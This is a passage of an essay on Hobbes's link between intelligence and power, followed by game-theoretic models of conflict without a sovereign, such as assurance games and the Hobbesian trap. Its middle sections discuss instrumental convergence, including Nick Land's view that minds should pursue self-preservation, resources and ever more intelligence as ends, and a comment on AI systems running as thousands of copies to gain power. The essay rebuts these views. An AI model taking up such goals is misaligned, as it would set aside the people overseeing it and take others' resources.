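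Legg and Hutter's measure partly answers the objection. Ruling the Soviet Union was one environment, and a complicated one. To score Stalin, we would have to average how well he would do in many others, including those where nobody obeys him. A dictator can achieve goals in many fields by giving orders to generals and engineers, but he would lose most of that ability if he lost his office. Still, someone who climbs to the top of a large state probably has skills that would work elsewhere. The objection has some force against people who think of intelligence mainly as a talent for mathematics.

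In Patel's view, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate. Patel points out that physicists don't run the world, and Hobbes would have agreed. Patel also suggests that extreme power may have less to do with skill at abstract reasoning than with height, though he gives no figures.

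Patel thinks intelligence matters more for the power of groups than for the power of individuals. Citing the economist Garett Jones, he says that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with income, while a nation's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the nation does. He attributes this to clever people benefiting those around them. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him and built a global empire. The national correlation may partly reflect the effect of wealth on test scores, since rich countries can afford the schools and health care that raise them.

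A reader's comment on the essay uses this point against Patel, who had argued that AI systems trained to excel at economically valuable tasks would not necessarily gain power. According to the comment, groups with more collective intelligence, and the material opportunity to use it, generally get their way at the expense of others. Human groups have to combine people with different talents, and it is hard to predict who will end up in charge. An AI could in principle combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's social sense and run as thousands of cooperating copies. This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence and power are only loosely connected, because that may reflect how talents are divided among humans. But it doesn't help with step 4, because someone who admires Trevithick admires a man who had very little power.

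### Dominance, bargaining power and ability

John Wentworth's post *Three Notions of “Power”* separates kinds of power that Patel and Hobbes group together. His first example is Zhu Di, emperor of China from 1402 to 1424. Foreign envoys brought him gifts and made a show of submission, and he often sent them home with gifts worth more than theirs. He had dominance, meaning others backed down before him, but it did not get him good terms of trade. Kevin Systrom, a founder of Instagram, had bargaining power, the ability to get things from others through trade. Facebook's purchase of his company for $1 billion in 2012 made him rich, though he had only 13 employees to command.

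Wentworth's third person is Benjamin Jesty, a dairy farmer. During a wave of smallpox in England in 1774, Jesty deliberately infected his wife and children with cowpox, a milder disease, because he knew that milkmaids who caught it became immune to smallpox. Louis XV of France died of smallpox the same year, despite his wealth and authority. Jesty had the ability to get what he wanted. The king could not have bought that ability, because hardly anyone knew how to immunize people and a buyer had no good way to tell those few from charlatans.

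Intelligence is closest to Jesty's kind of power. Wentworth notes that ability has many dimensions. Knowing how to prevent smallpox does not help anyone prove a theorem, although skill at solving poorly understood problems might carry over between fields. Dominance and money each rank people in a single order. With ability, one person can be best at medicine and another at music, so more people can excel, though this would not satisfy someone like Commodus, who must come first in everything.

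In the comments, one critic argues that Wentworth makes dominance look like a leftover animal instinct, when its core is the ability to make credible threats. Such threats underlie law, taxes and defence. People can also use them to get money, as in a robbery, and money can buy a gun. This seems right, and it means the three kinds of power are distinct but not independent. Jesty's knowledge could have made him rich if people had believed him. But somebody who admires what he did for his family is admiring something quite different from the emperor's court.

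### Admiring, wanting and using

Step 4 also has a problem that doesn't depend on how we define intelligence. Suppose a detective admires the planning behind a bank robbery. The plan was a means to the robbers' goal, so in Hobbes's sense it was part of their power. The detective admires this power but doesn't want the robbers to use it or to succeed.

He doesn't necessarily want it for himself, either. Hobbes describes the intellectual virtues as abilities that people praise, value and "desire should be in themselves", as if these always went together. Many people admire great violinists without wanting to play the violin. Others want an ability they don't admire, such as a talent for flattery.

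A patient who chooses a brilliant surgeon values her skill as a means. This fits Hobbes's definition of a person's worth as what others would give for the use of their power, so the patient's admiration is a way of valuing power. But a person who enjoys Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes may value the reasoning for its own sake and would enjoy it just as much if it had no use. Good reasoning is generally useful, so it is a form of power, but it doesn't follow that this person values it for that reason or would value other forms of power, such as an army.

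Admiration for Euclid is hard to reconcile with the view that honour is an opinion of power, because a dead man has no present means to obtain anything. Hobbes says people revere the ancients because they compete with the living and not with the dead, so they praise the dead too highly in order to "obscure the glory" of their rivals. No doubt some people do this, but it doesn't explain schoolchildren's admiration for Euclid, since they have no rival geometers to put down.

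The definitions therefore show only that people who admire intelligence admire something useful for getting power, not that they all value power.

### When the means becomes the end

A few writers start from instrumental convergence and go further, proposing that we should value the means for their own sake. A blogger known as Roko proposed a theory of ethics that adopts as an end whatever most agents would do as a means, regardless of their goals. He called these ends "universal instrumental values" and thought them more objective than ordinary human values because they did not depend on what any particular species happened to like. Richard Hollerith's similar "goal system zero" had two aims. The first was to make the process that carries out goals more secure and robust, which would probably mean sending machines out from Earth in all directions and building the capacity for vast computations.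 The second was to develop a better model of reality, mainly through physics and cosmology.

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, replied to Roko with the example of driving. Driving a car is useful for buying chocolate, getting to dinner parties and making more cars, and almost any agent will find it useful to travel. By Roko's rule, we should then value driving for itself and drive around with no destination. Roko had mentioned creativity as one of his values but not driving, and Yudkowsky suspected that Roko was picking out whatever already appealed to human beings. Valuing the trip as well as the chocolate also counts the same benefit twice.

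Yudkowsky also objected to the claim of objectivity. The question of how many agents would do a given thing has one answer, once we settle which possible agents to count and how, but so does the question of how much health there is in a certain place. By that standard, health is just as objective a value. An agent that cares only about making paperclips could agree that most agents find travel useful without seeing that as a reason to change its goals. Caring whether a value is widely shared is itself a preference that only some minds have. Roko later conceded that the criticism was largely correct.

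Other critics raised a problem that bears more directly on Hobbes. Suppose one agent wants as much pleasure in the world as possible and another wants as much suffering. Both find resources useful, but each wants the other to have as few as possible, so their agreement about what is useful gives them something to fight over. One reader pointed out that destroying every agent with different goals would also be useful to almost anybody, so Roko's rule might make it a value in its own right. Another replied that this usually takes far too many resources to be worth doing. That is reasonable, but it gives no reason to spare rivals who are easy to destroy.

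In the boldest version of the proposal, the philosopher Nick Land holds that the drives Omohundro described, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, are the only ends that matter, and that the most important is the drive to become more intelligent. As evidence, he claims that nature has never produced a final value except by exaggerating an instrumental one. This is partly right, since people probably like sweet food because the taste for it helped their ancestors survive. But the origin of a desire doesn't determine what it is a desire for. Someone eating cake, for example, is not trying to have more descendants and has no obligation to try.

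Land calls his alternative the "will-to-think", and explains it by changing a well-known thought experiment. In the original, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill. He refuses because he is against killing and knows that the pill would lead him to kill people. In Land's version, the pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might also change his values in ways he cannot foresee without taking it. Land thinks Gandhi has to choose between intelligence and his present values. He also thinks that anyone who trusts something above intelligence cannot defend that choice by thinking, because they would already be relying on thought.

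This is a false choice, because Gandhi could look for other ways to become more intelligent and pick the one least likely to damage his values. He could also start by working out what preserving a value would mean, or how to tell an improvement in one's values from a corruption of them. A defender of Land can say that the pill is only an illustration, because thinking about such questions for long enough will change a person's values anyway. That sometimes happens, but people can also learn a great deal of mathematics without changing what they care about, and some study the foundations of ethics and keep the values they started with. The claim that we cannot question thought without relying on it is not enough for Land's argument, because we can rely on something without valuing it most. For example, a person who uses arithmetic to work out how much to give to charity relies on arithmetic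 completely but still cares more about the charity.

Land also argues that minds devoted to their own intelligence will outcompete the rest. This is a claim about which minds selection favours, and it doesn't show that intelligence is worth wanting for itself. People who do want it for itself would be hard to live beside peacefully. Hobbes's moderates would be content once they were safe, but an agent that wants ever more computation has a use for its neighbours' land and energy even when it is safe.

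### Does admiration lead to conflict?

Most people who admire intelligence have no such plans, but their admiration can still cause more ordinary quarrels. In *De Cive*, Hobbes writes that glory, like honour, consists in comparison, so "if all men have it no man hath it". If ten people care only about their rank in wit, nobody can rise unless someone else falls, even if all of them become better educated. *Human Interaction in the State of Nature* (Irrera, 2017) describes competition for glory, reputation and honour in Hobbes as a zero-sum game.

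People are particularly sensitive about their wit. *The Citizen*, the English version of Hobbes's *De Cive*, has a section on "the discord arising from comparison of wits". In chapter 10 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that agreeing with someone honours his judgment, while disagreeing with him reproaches him with error, or with folly if the disagreement is about many things. People who want to be thought clever can therefore insult each other merely by holding different opinions.

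This rivalry comes from wanting to be admired more than others. A person who simply admires someone else's mind has no reason to want fewer good minds in the world. Irrera also finds support in Hobbes for a less competitive attitude. She argues that Hobbes's people seek reputation for its uses, not as a good in itself, and cites a passage in *De Cive* where he says a man should value himself by what he can do without the help of others. Meeting that standard doesn't require anyone else to do worse. The vainglorious are more dangerous because they expect precedence even over their equals or superiors in power, and others are bound to disappoint them.

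In *The evolution of prestige*, the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White (2001) distinguish dominance, which rests on force or the threat of force, from prestige, which is deference that people give freely. They argue that natural selection favoured people who could pick out the most successful members of their group and copy them. A learner who flatters and defers to a skilled hunter gets to spend time near him and copy him more accurately. On this theory, admiration looks more like a trade than a contest, because learners give deference in exchange for access to knowledge. The learner does value a kind of power, since he wants skills that will help him get what he wants, but the hunter keeps his own skill when he passes it on.

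People can still compete for prestige. A hunter can teach only so many people, and two hunters may want the same followers. But where people are free to withhold their deference, being useful is a better way to win it than threatening them. *The Big Man Mechanism* (Henrich, Chudek and Boyd, 2015) cites anthropological evidence from diverse societies that leadership based on prestige may provide a foundation for cooperation. It uses formal models to explore when people's tendency to copy prestigious individuals could spread cooperation through a group, and how this might favour genes that make leaders more helpful.

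The same person can have both dominance and prestige, however. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, in *Dominance in humans*, note that holding an official position tends to bring out dominance, that traits which help someone dominate can also benefit others, and that people sometimes mistake signs of dominance for signs of prestige. A strong fighter who protects the village, for example, has both dominance and prestige. Admirers who mistake one for the other may reward a bully.

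Odzuck argues in *War by Other Means?* that Hobbes thought education could not cure everyone of the craving for superiority, so he gave incurable power-seekers reasons to support the state. The sovereign can hand out titles and offices, which let ambitious people stand above others without fighting, and economic life lets them compete for riches. These outlets need someone to protect property and decide which honours count, so they are not available under anarchy, whereas prestige requires no sovereign.

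The peace that Odzuck describes also has drawbacks. Power-seekers can appear civil in public while they exploit and betray their fellow citizens, and the rich can corrupt judges and witnesses. The old standards of honour also persist. In a passage of *Leviathan* that Odzuck quotes, Hobbes complains that the law makes duelling a capital crime, yet a man who refuses a duel faces contempt, and sometimes the sovereign thinks him unfit for promotion in war.

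## Which game describes agents with no common authority?

Since the late 1960s, philosophers have proposed more than half a dozen games as models of Hobbes's state of nature. They disagree partly because they are modelling different problems. In *Hobbes and game theory revisited*, Eggers (2011) distinguishes three problems that readers often treat as one: whether to attack first, whether to keep an agreement, and how to leave the state of nature by setting up a sovereign. He thinks the first matters most, because Hobbes wants to convince citizens that life without a government would be terrible, and his case would only be stronger if there were no way out.

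Most of this debate is about what Hobbes meant. A game can fit his text and still describe people badly, so each reading needs testing against both his words and what people are like.

### Is attacking best even against peaceful people?

On the oldest reading, the state of nature is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which attacking is best whatever the other player does. *Unravelling into war* (Schaefer and Sohn, 2021) traces this reading to John Rawls, who called the state of nature the "classical example" of the game, and to David Gauthier, who in 1969 compared it to international disarmament. On this reading, if two rival states agreed to destroy their missiles, each would secretly keep some even if it were certain that the other had destroyed all of its own. The reading predicts war wherever there is no sovereign, as Hobbes does, and it fits his warning about being the first to carry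 out an agreement.

But the prisoner's dilemma gives distrust no role, because each player would attack even a neighbour he trusted completely. It also fits Hobbes's moderates badly, since they seem to prefer mutual peace to a successful attack. Gauthier himself changed his view. *The Explanation of Conflict in Hobbes's Leviathan* (Piirimäe, 2006) quotes him as writing in 1988 that the state of nature is not a true prisoner's dilemma but appears to be one, because passions undermine what would otherwise be a rational agreement.

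If moderates do prefer peace, two of them face an assurance game. Moehler (2009), in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*, finds support for this in Hobbes's laws of nature, the rules that reason recommends to anyone who wants to survive. The second law tells people to give up their right to everything if others will do the same, and the third tells them to keep their agreements. Moehler treats these as separate steps. On his reading, people in the state of nature lack only the assurance that others will cooperate, and the temptation to cheat becomes a problem once they have founded a society.

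In Moehler's example, mutual peace is worth 4 to a player, attacking a peaceful neighbour is worth 3, mutual attack is worth 0, and being attacked while peaceful is worth −2. If the neighbour will keep the peace with probability p, keeping the peace has an expected value of 4p − 2(1 − p) and attacking has an expected value of 3p, so peace is the better choice only when p is above 2/3. If we change the −2 to −20, to represent a likely death, this threshold rises to 20/21, or about 95 percent. So people who all prefer mutual peace may still attack each other when they are only fairly confident of each other's intentions.

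Schaefer and Sohn object that this game doesn't predict war, since mutual peace is also an equilibrium. They add that people who can talk or act in turn should be able to reach it. Acting in turn would help, because if I disarm first and you can see that I have, your best reply is to disarm too. Talk helps less, because even a player who plans to attack does better if the other is peaceful (3 instead of 0 in Moehler's example), so he would promise peace too.

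Gabriella Slomp and Manfredi La Manna have proposed the game of chicken instead, because they think people would rather submit than fight to the death. The timid would then give way to the bold, and this pecking order could keep the peace. Piirimäe answers that submission isn't safe, since a master can send his subjects to fight for him, and that Hobbes thinks most men would rather risk their lives than leave an insult unavenged. Eggers adds that someone who waits to be attacked may be dead before he can surrender. Eggers's point is convincing for an ambush but less so for a demand from a visibly stronger force. In Hobbes's account of conquest, the losers submit in return for their lives.

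### When a moderate meets a dominator

None of these games allows for two kinds of people. In *Why We Can't All Just Get Along*, Dodds and Shoemaker (2002) argue for a combination called the assurance dilemma, in which a moderate has the preferences of the assurance game and a dominator has those of the prisoner's dilemma. The table below shows this game with the payoffs from the earlier tables, listing the moderate's payoff first.

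| Moderate (rows), dominator (columns) | Peace | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Attack | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The dominator does best by attacking, whatever the moderate does. The moderate would keep the peace with a peaceful neighbour, but he can work out that the dominator will attack, so he attacks too. Both end up with a payoff of 2, although both would have preferred mutual peace.

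Eggers accepts this game but says it covers only one kind of meeting. Two dominators still play a prisoner's dilemma, two moderates still play an assurance game, and a moderate often can't tell which kind of neighbour he is facing. Eggers thinks the moderate should attack either way, based on the maximin rule, under which a player chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is worth 1 to him if he chooses peace and 2 if he attacks.

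This argument is too quick because the rule doesn't account for how likely the worst outcome is. If attacking can also get you killed, death is the worst outcome of both actions, so the rule doesn't favour either. Moehler cites the philosopher Gregory Kavka's argument that attackers expose themselves to defensive violence and make themselves the first targets for elimination. A moderate who weighs the odds will attack only if he is likely enough to meet a dominator. If other moderates keep the peace, attacking is better under the payoffs in the table only when more than half of his neighbours are dominators, or more than a third under Moehler's payoffs. Later models, including Hun Chung's, build each player's doubts about the others' preferences into the game.

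Dominators may matter less to Hobbes than this suggests. Schaefer and Sohn notice that in chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes mentions dominators only after he has argued for striking first. Eggers notices this too, and stresses that Hobbes then brings them in with the word "also". On this reading, dominators make the war worse but aren't needed to start it, so something else has to make moderates afraid of each other.

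### Glory or hunger

Piirimäe thinks it is glory. He starts from the assurance game and supposes that people also care about how far they come out ahead of others. A player's utility is then

U = own payoff − α × other's payoff

where α is 0 for someone who cares only about his own payoff and 1 for someone who cares only about the difference. If α is 1/2, mutual peace falls in value from 4 to 2, but attacking a peaceful player falls only from 3 to 2.5. Mutual attack is now worth 1 and being attacked while peaceful is worth −0.5, so attacking is best whatever the other does. The assurance game has become a prisoner's dilemma. With these payoffs, any α above 1/3 has the same effect. Piirimäe thinks Hobbes's text supports payoffs of 3.5 for attacking a peaceful player and 0.5 for being the victim, and then an α of just over 1/7 is enough.

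Eggers objects that glory, as Hobbes describes it in chapter 13, is a refusal to put up with insults and has little to do with striking first. Piirimäe himself says that most people seek glory only in this defensive way. He relies on fear to explain why people who don't seek glory recklessly would attack. Under Piirimäe's preferred payoffs, such a person should attack if there is more than a 25 percent chance that his neighbour is a reckless glory-seeker. This comes close to the assurance dilemma again, with glory explaining why some people are dominators.

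Eggers looks for the cause of conflict in need. When two people want something that neither needs, such as a gold cup, moderates give way and only two dominators fight. But suppose two travellers in a desert find only enough water for one. Whoever gives way dies, so a moderate fights as hard as a dominator. Eggers calls this a zero-sum game because one player can survive only if the other dies, and there is no peaceful outcome for them to prefer.

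He argues that shortages in some places or seasons are enough to cause conflict, because people who foresee them will try to build up stocks and power in advance, even by attacking neighbours who seem peaceful. Violence then discourages farming, which makes shortages more common.

This explains how people with no desire for conquest could come to fear each other. But the fight is zero-sum only if exactly one traveller survives it. If both might die, both would do better to draw lots, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result. The argument that occasional shortages lead to general war is also weaker than Eggers suggests. A family that expects a bad harvest has a reason to store grain, and whether it also has a reason to attack its neighbours depends on how often shortages come and how dangerous raiding is.

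### When the same people meet again

So far each pair of players has met only once. Neighbours usually meet again, so they can punish an earlier attack. Kavka in 1983 and Jean Hampton in 1986 both modelled the state of nature as a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

If we treat the payoffs in the earlier prisoner's dilemma as amounts, a player gets 3 a round for mutual peace, 4 for attacking a peaceful player and 2 for mutual attack. Each player keeps the peace until the other attacks, then attacks in every later round. Let δ be how much the next round counts compared with the present one.

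Peace for ever: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

Attack now: 4 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ)

The attacker gains 1 today and loses 1 in every later round. Peace is therefore at least as good as attacking when the discount factor δ is 1/2 or more. The threat of retaliation is believable because attacking is the best reply once each player expects the other to attack.

Premise 4 can therefore fail even when every encounter is a prisoner's dilemma. But peace is not guaranteed, because constant attack is still an equilibrium. The folk theorem shows that infinitely many mixtures of peace and attack are also equilibria when players care enough about the future. Schaefer and Sohn reject the repeated game as a reading of Hobbes because he thought war was certain, while the game allows other outcomes.

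Hobbes nevertheless uses similar reasoning. In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, he imagines a "Foole" who says there is no such thing as justice and asks why anyone should keep a promise when he would gain by breaking it. Hobbes replies that nobody survives in a state of war without allies, and that a man who declares it reasonable to deceive those who help him can expect only his own strength to protect him. He may get away with a betrayal, but he can't rely on it. In the repeated game, the Foole counts today's gain of 1 but not the later losses. His allies' refusal to take him back is the permanent retaliation.

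Hobbes gives this answer only for cases where the other side has already performed or some power can enforce the promise. He still thinks performing first is foolish. This position is hard to hold because, as Gauthier argued, if I know you have good reason to perform second, I have good reason to perform first. Hobbes needs enough Fooles to make performing first dangerous, but few enough that people can still form alliances.

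Hampton attributed the war to short-sightedness, arguing that people fail to see they are in a long game and so attack as if they would never meet again. Schaefer and Sohn object that Hobbes never blames the war on foolish people and thinks striking first is rational. Moehler argues that people who see ahead are playing an assurance game, because they cannot be sure that others will cooperate.

A calculation supports him. Suppose δ is 0.8 and each player chooses between the strategy above and attacking in every round. The table shows the row player's average payoff per round, with later rounds counting for less.

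| Row player | Other keeps peace until attacked | Other always attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps peace until attacked | 3 | 1.8 |
| Always attacks | 2.4 | 2 |

This is an assurance game that requires little trust, since starting peacefully is better if the other player is more than 25 percent likely to do the same. A player who starts peacefully risks little, because meeting an attacker means losing only one round.

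### Where retaliation fails

That last point depends on the parties surviving the first round. Hampton thought that people could teach others the benefits of cooperation by cooperating first. One of her examples is an agreement to swap a horse for a cow. Piirimäe replies that the deal Hobbes has in mind is closer to mutual disarmament, where a mistake may be fatal.

Suppose a surprise attack kills its victim with probability k, and the survivor then gets 3 a round in safety. Peace now requires δ to be at least 1/(2 − k). If half of such attacks kill, the next round has to count at least two thirds as much as the present one. If they always kill, no δ below 1 is enough, because the victim can never retaliate. The vulnerability Hobbes describes, in which even the weakest can kill the strongest, is therefore a greater threat to peace than greed.

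Short lives have a similar effect. If a man values next year 80 percent as much as this year, but there is a 60 percent chance that he and his neighbour will both live to see it, δ is 0.48 and the threat fails. If both know which round is the last, they have no reason to keep the peace in it. They also have no reason to keep it in the round before, since war will follow whatever they do, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Moehler notes that peace can be rational in such a game if players lack full information about each other, though cooperation becomes harder to sustain near the end.

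Mistakes raise the threshold for δ only slightly, but they limit how long peace lasts. If each round carries a 10 percent chance that a false alarm sets off permanent retaliation, δ has to be about 0.56 instead of 0.5. Peace then lasts ten rounds on average, and the war that follows never ends. The players could instead agree to retaliate for two rounds before making peace again. This deters less, so δ has to be at least about 0.62 even without mistakes.

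Peace is also harder to keep in a large population. Suppose 100 people live in one area, each meets one of the other 99 at random every day, and only the victim of an attack retaliates. The attacker faces retaliation about once in 99 days, so he is deterred only if he values the next day at least 99 percent as much as the present one. If everyone heard about the attack and joined in the retaliation, 50 percent would again be enough. Peace in a large group therefore depends on people who are willing to punish attacks on strangers.

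### Can people police one another?

Hobbes's critic John Locke thought that people could live in peace without a government, up to a point, though he accepted that such peace is insecure. *Punishment and disagreement in the state of nature* (Barrett, 2019) compares Hobbes's and Locke's accounts using game theory and experimental evidence, especially on the effects of punishment in public goods games.

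In a typical game of this kind, four players have 20 tokens each and can put any number into a common pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player. If all four put in everything, each ends up with 32. A player who keeps his 20 while the others contribute everything gets 44 and leaves them with 24 each. If players can also spend 1 token to fine someone else 3, five fines leave the player who kept his tokens with 29, less than he would have had by contributing. But a selfish player would leave the others to pay for the fines.

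In laboratory experiments, many people do pay to punish others, and contributions are usually higher when players can punish. But the punishment doesn't always fall on cheats, because some players fine generous contributors or take revenge on people they suspect of having fined them. Laboratory fines also can't kill anyone, and the experimenter enforces the rules, much as a sovereign would.

Barrett concludes that we need government more to keep the peace among people who disagree about morality than to control wicked or relentlessly selfish people. Suppose two families each sincerely believe that the other has moved a boundary stone. Each takes the other's sheep as a penalty and regards the other's penalty as a further theft. If they were more willing to punish, the feud would only get worse. Such disagreement is a problem for Hobbes's argument as well as Locke's, because it gives honest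 people a reason to fight even if none of them wants more power.

### What a sovereign would have to do

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, only force will help. Everyone is always tempted to cheat, so the sovereign has to be able to detect and punish anybody. Moehler thinks this describes the Foole once society exists. In his example, a Foole gets 6 by cheating undetected and −2 if the sovereign catches and executes him. If he puts the chance of being caught at 3/8, cheating is worth 3 to him, which is less than the 4 he gets by keeping faith. Moehler concludes that the sovereign must always punish the Foole, and may exclude or even kill him. The threat of permanent retaliation comes from the sovereign, not from the individuals in the state of nature.

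In an assurance game, people need trust, and force is only one way to provide it. Two states that both want to disarm might need only inspectors who can count missiles, or an agreement to destroy them a few at a time. In the assurance dilemma, someone has to restrain the dominators, but the moderates also have to know that the dominators are restrained, or they will keep attacking out of fear. Dodds and Shoemaker therefore treat the sovereign as an important source of information.

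Neither threats nor trust would help the travellers in the desert. A man who will die without the water has little to fear from a judge, and the other traveller's honesty makes no difference to him. Eggers thinks a sovereign makes such meetings rarer by protecting farmers' harvests, so that they have a reason to plant, and by distributing goods better.

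## Can fear start a war that nobody wants?

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. The burglar would rather leave quietly, and the householder would be glad to let him. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and so shoot first. He may also think the householder expects him to shoot, and so on. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Economists now use the term "Hobbesian trap" for a conflict that starts this way even though both sides prefer peace.

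The story leaves out where the fear comes from. If both men know that neither wants to shoot, they are in an assurance game and can lower their guns. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied such spirals of fear between states, thought they persist partly because the people in them don't understand what is happening. Baliga and Sjöström (2004) showed in *Arms Races and Negotiations* that these spirals can also occur among people who understand them perfectly, as long as each has a small doubt about the other.

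### How 10 percent can frighten everyone

Suppose two neighbouring states each decide whether to arm, without knowing what the other will do. Arming reduces a state's payoff by c, which covers the expense and whatever else the leader has to give up, and each leader knows only his own c. A state gains m if it arms and its rival doesn't, and loses d if its rival arms and it doesn't. The table shows one state's payoffs.

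| | Rival arms | Rival stays unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | −c | m − c |
| Stay unarmed | −d | 0 |

Suppose the cost c is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, with m = 0.1 and d = 1. The 10 percent of states with costs below 0.1 resemble Hobbes's dominators and arm whatever their rivals do. The other 90 percent like mutual restraint best, but would arm if they were sure their rival was arming.

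Now take a state with a cost of 0.15. It knows there is at least a 10 percent chance that its rival will arm. If it stays unarmed, it expects to lose 0.1. If it arms, it pays 0.15 but has a 90 percent chance of gaining 0.1, so it expects to lose only 0.06. It therefore arms, and so does every state with a cost below 0.19. But its rival can do the same calculation, so the chance of facing an armed rival is really at least 19 percent, which is enough to frighten states with costs up to 0.271. In general, if a state thinks its rival will arm with probability p, it arms when

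c < pd + (1 − p)m

The threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.19, 0.271 and 0.344. After 22 steps it covers 90 percent of states, and it approaches 1 as the steps continue. Each leader reasons through all these steps, with no time passing between them, and then arms. Every state pays for weapons, at an average cost of 0.5, when mutual restraint would have cost nothing. Even the states that would have armed anyway are worse off than under mutual restraint.

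If d is 0.6 instead of 1, the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.15, then to 0.175, and levels off at 0.2. States with costs above 0.6 now prefer to stay unarmed even against an armed rival, which limits how much any state has to fear. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, give a formula for the final threshold, which for costs between 0 and 1 is m/(1 − (d − m)). Fear still doubles the share of states that arm, from 10 to 20 percent, and raises the chance that at least one of two neighbours arms from 19 to 36 percent.

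### Few aggressors and many doubts

The result depends on how costs vary among states. Baliga and Sjöström show that every state must arm if, for every cost c, the share of states with costs below c is at least c/d. An even spread of costs meets this condition when d is at least 1.

Suppose instead that most states find arming expensive. The share with costs below c is c², so only 1 percent have costs below 0.1 and 25 percent have costs below 0.5. With d at 1, the threshold now stops at about 0.11, and only about 1.2 percent of states arm. General arming is still an equilibrium if everyone expects it, but it is no longer the only one. The trap therefore requires, besides a few aggressors, a group almost as ready to arm as they are, another group slightly less ready, and so on.

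*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) uses a model without these intermediate groups. Players are either normal or bad, like the moderates and dominators of the assurance dilemma. With the payoffs used there, normal players can keep the peace unless the chance of meeting a bad one is above 50 percent. They can still keep it when the chance is 10 percent, because there are no slightly less peaceful players who would be frightened first. Real leaders surely differ by degrees, but whether they differ in the way the trap requires is an empirical question.

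Hun Chung's *Hobbes's State of Nature* (2015) applies the same kind of reasoning to Hobbes, using Bayesian game theory, which studies players who are unsure what kind of player they face. Chung argues that Hobbes blames war mainly on uncertainty, not selfishness, and shows that general conflict can break out even when most people would strictly prefer to cooperate. Hobbes makes a similar point in *De Cive*, writing that "though the wicked were fewer than the righteous, yet because we cannot distinguish them", we have to suspect everybody.

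Chung also finds that the value people place on their own lives is central to Hobbes's pessimistic conclusion. The arms model shows how this could work if d stands for the risk of being killed while defenceless. As d rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and then 0.9, the share of states that arm rises from 20 percent to 33 and then 50 percent. When d reaches 1, they all arm. Hobbes, however, counts fear of death among the passions that incline people to peace. Someone who values his life has a reason to strike before a neighbour does, but also a reason to stay out of fights. Which reason is stronger depends on how dangerous attacking is compared with waiting.

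### When fear deters

In the arms model, fear spreads because d is larger than m, so a state gains more by arming against an armed rival than against an unarmed one. This makes arming decisions strategic complements. If we swap the numbers, so that m is 0.6 and d is 0.1, they become strategic substitutes. Out of greed, 60 percent of states would arm against a rival that was certain to stay unarmed. But each state knows that its rival may also be tempted to arm, and arming against an armed rival gains a state only 0.1. This possibility deters some of these states, so only 40 percent arm in equilibrium.

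In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) ask when each case applies. Two players each hold half of a territory and can challenge the other by claiming more. If only one does, the other can concede or fight. If both do, they fight. Each player faces a penalty for making a challenge, the size of which only that player knows, and conflict imposes a further penalty on both. A player who challenges alone may have a better chance of winning if the other fights.

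The numbers in the table are invented. The whole territory is worth 1 to each player, and a share is worth the square root of its size, so half is worth about 0.71. A player therefore loses more if his half is taken than he gains if he takes the other half. The two middle columns show what a player gains by challenging, before subtracting his private cost.

| Cost of conflict | Lone challenger's chance of winning | Gain if the rival challenges too | Gain if the rival doesn't | Actions are |
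|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.40 | 0.29 | complements |
| 0.1 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.27 | substitutes |
| 0.3 | 90% | 0.20 | 0.29 | substitutes |

In the top row, a player who lets his rival challenge alone has only a 10 percent chance of winning a fight and will have to concede everything, so he does better to challenge too and have an even chance. In the middle row, he could keep a little land by conceding, so he has less reason to challenge. In the bottom row, a fight costs so much that the prospect of one discourages him from challenging. The actions are therefore complements only if the first-mover advantage is large and the cost of conflict is fairly low. Land must also be worth more to a player when he has less of it. If the territory is valued as all-or-nothing prestige, the actions are substitutes.

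Raising the cost of conflict can make it more likely. A player who faces a challenge will give up more land to avoid a costlier war, which makes challenges more profitable. If a lone challenger has a 70 percent chance of winning, conflict becomes more likely as its cost rises to 0.3 and less likely after that. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that this may explain the many provocations and proxy wars of the Cold War.

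They also point out that the model has an important limit, because a player who doesn't challenge can always avoid a fight by conceding. The victim of an ambush cannot, which was Eggers's objection to the game of chicken. With such surprise attacks, a high cost of conflict and a large first-mover advantage could make the actions complements.

A show of strength may make a rival back down when actions are substitutes, but provoke an attack when they are complements. Leaders can misjudge which situation they are in. British and German leaders before the First World War believed that attackers had the advantage, but trench warfare favoured defenders.

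### Standing down and talking

One way out of the trap is to visibly give up the ability to attack. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) analyses this with a model of surprise attack. Suppose two sides each hold half of a territory worth 100. War costs each of them 18, and striking first raises the chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent. Each leader also has a private cost of attacking, spread evenly between 0 and 19. Attacking a peaceful neighbour brings an expected 52 before the private cost, compared with 50 for peace, so only leaders with private costs below 2, about a tenth of them, would do it. But a leader who expects an attack gets 32 before his private cost if he attacks too and only 12 if he waits, so by the same reasoning as before, everyone attacks.

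Now suppose that each side first decides whether to mobilize, that both can see the result, and that only a mobilized side can attack. The aggressive tenth always mobilize. If a leader with a high private cost doesn't mobilize, he risks facing an aggressive rival, but he avoids frightening a rival who would fight only in response to his mobilization. In equilibrium, about 81 percent of leaders don't mobilize, and the chance of war falls from certainty to about 21 percent. If more than about half of leaders were aggressive, everyone would mobilize and war would again be certain.

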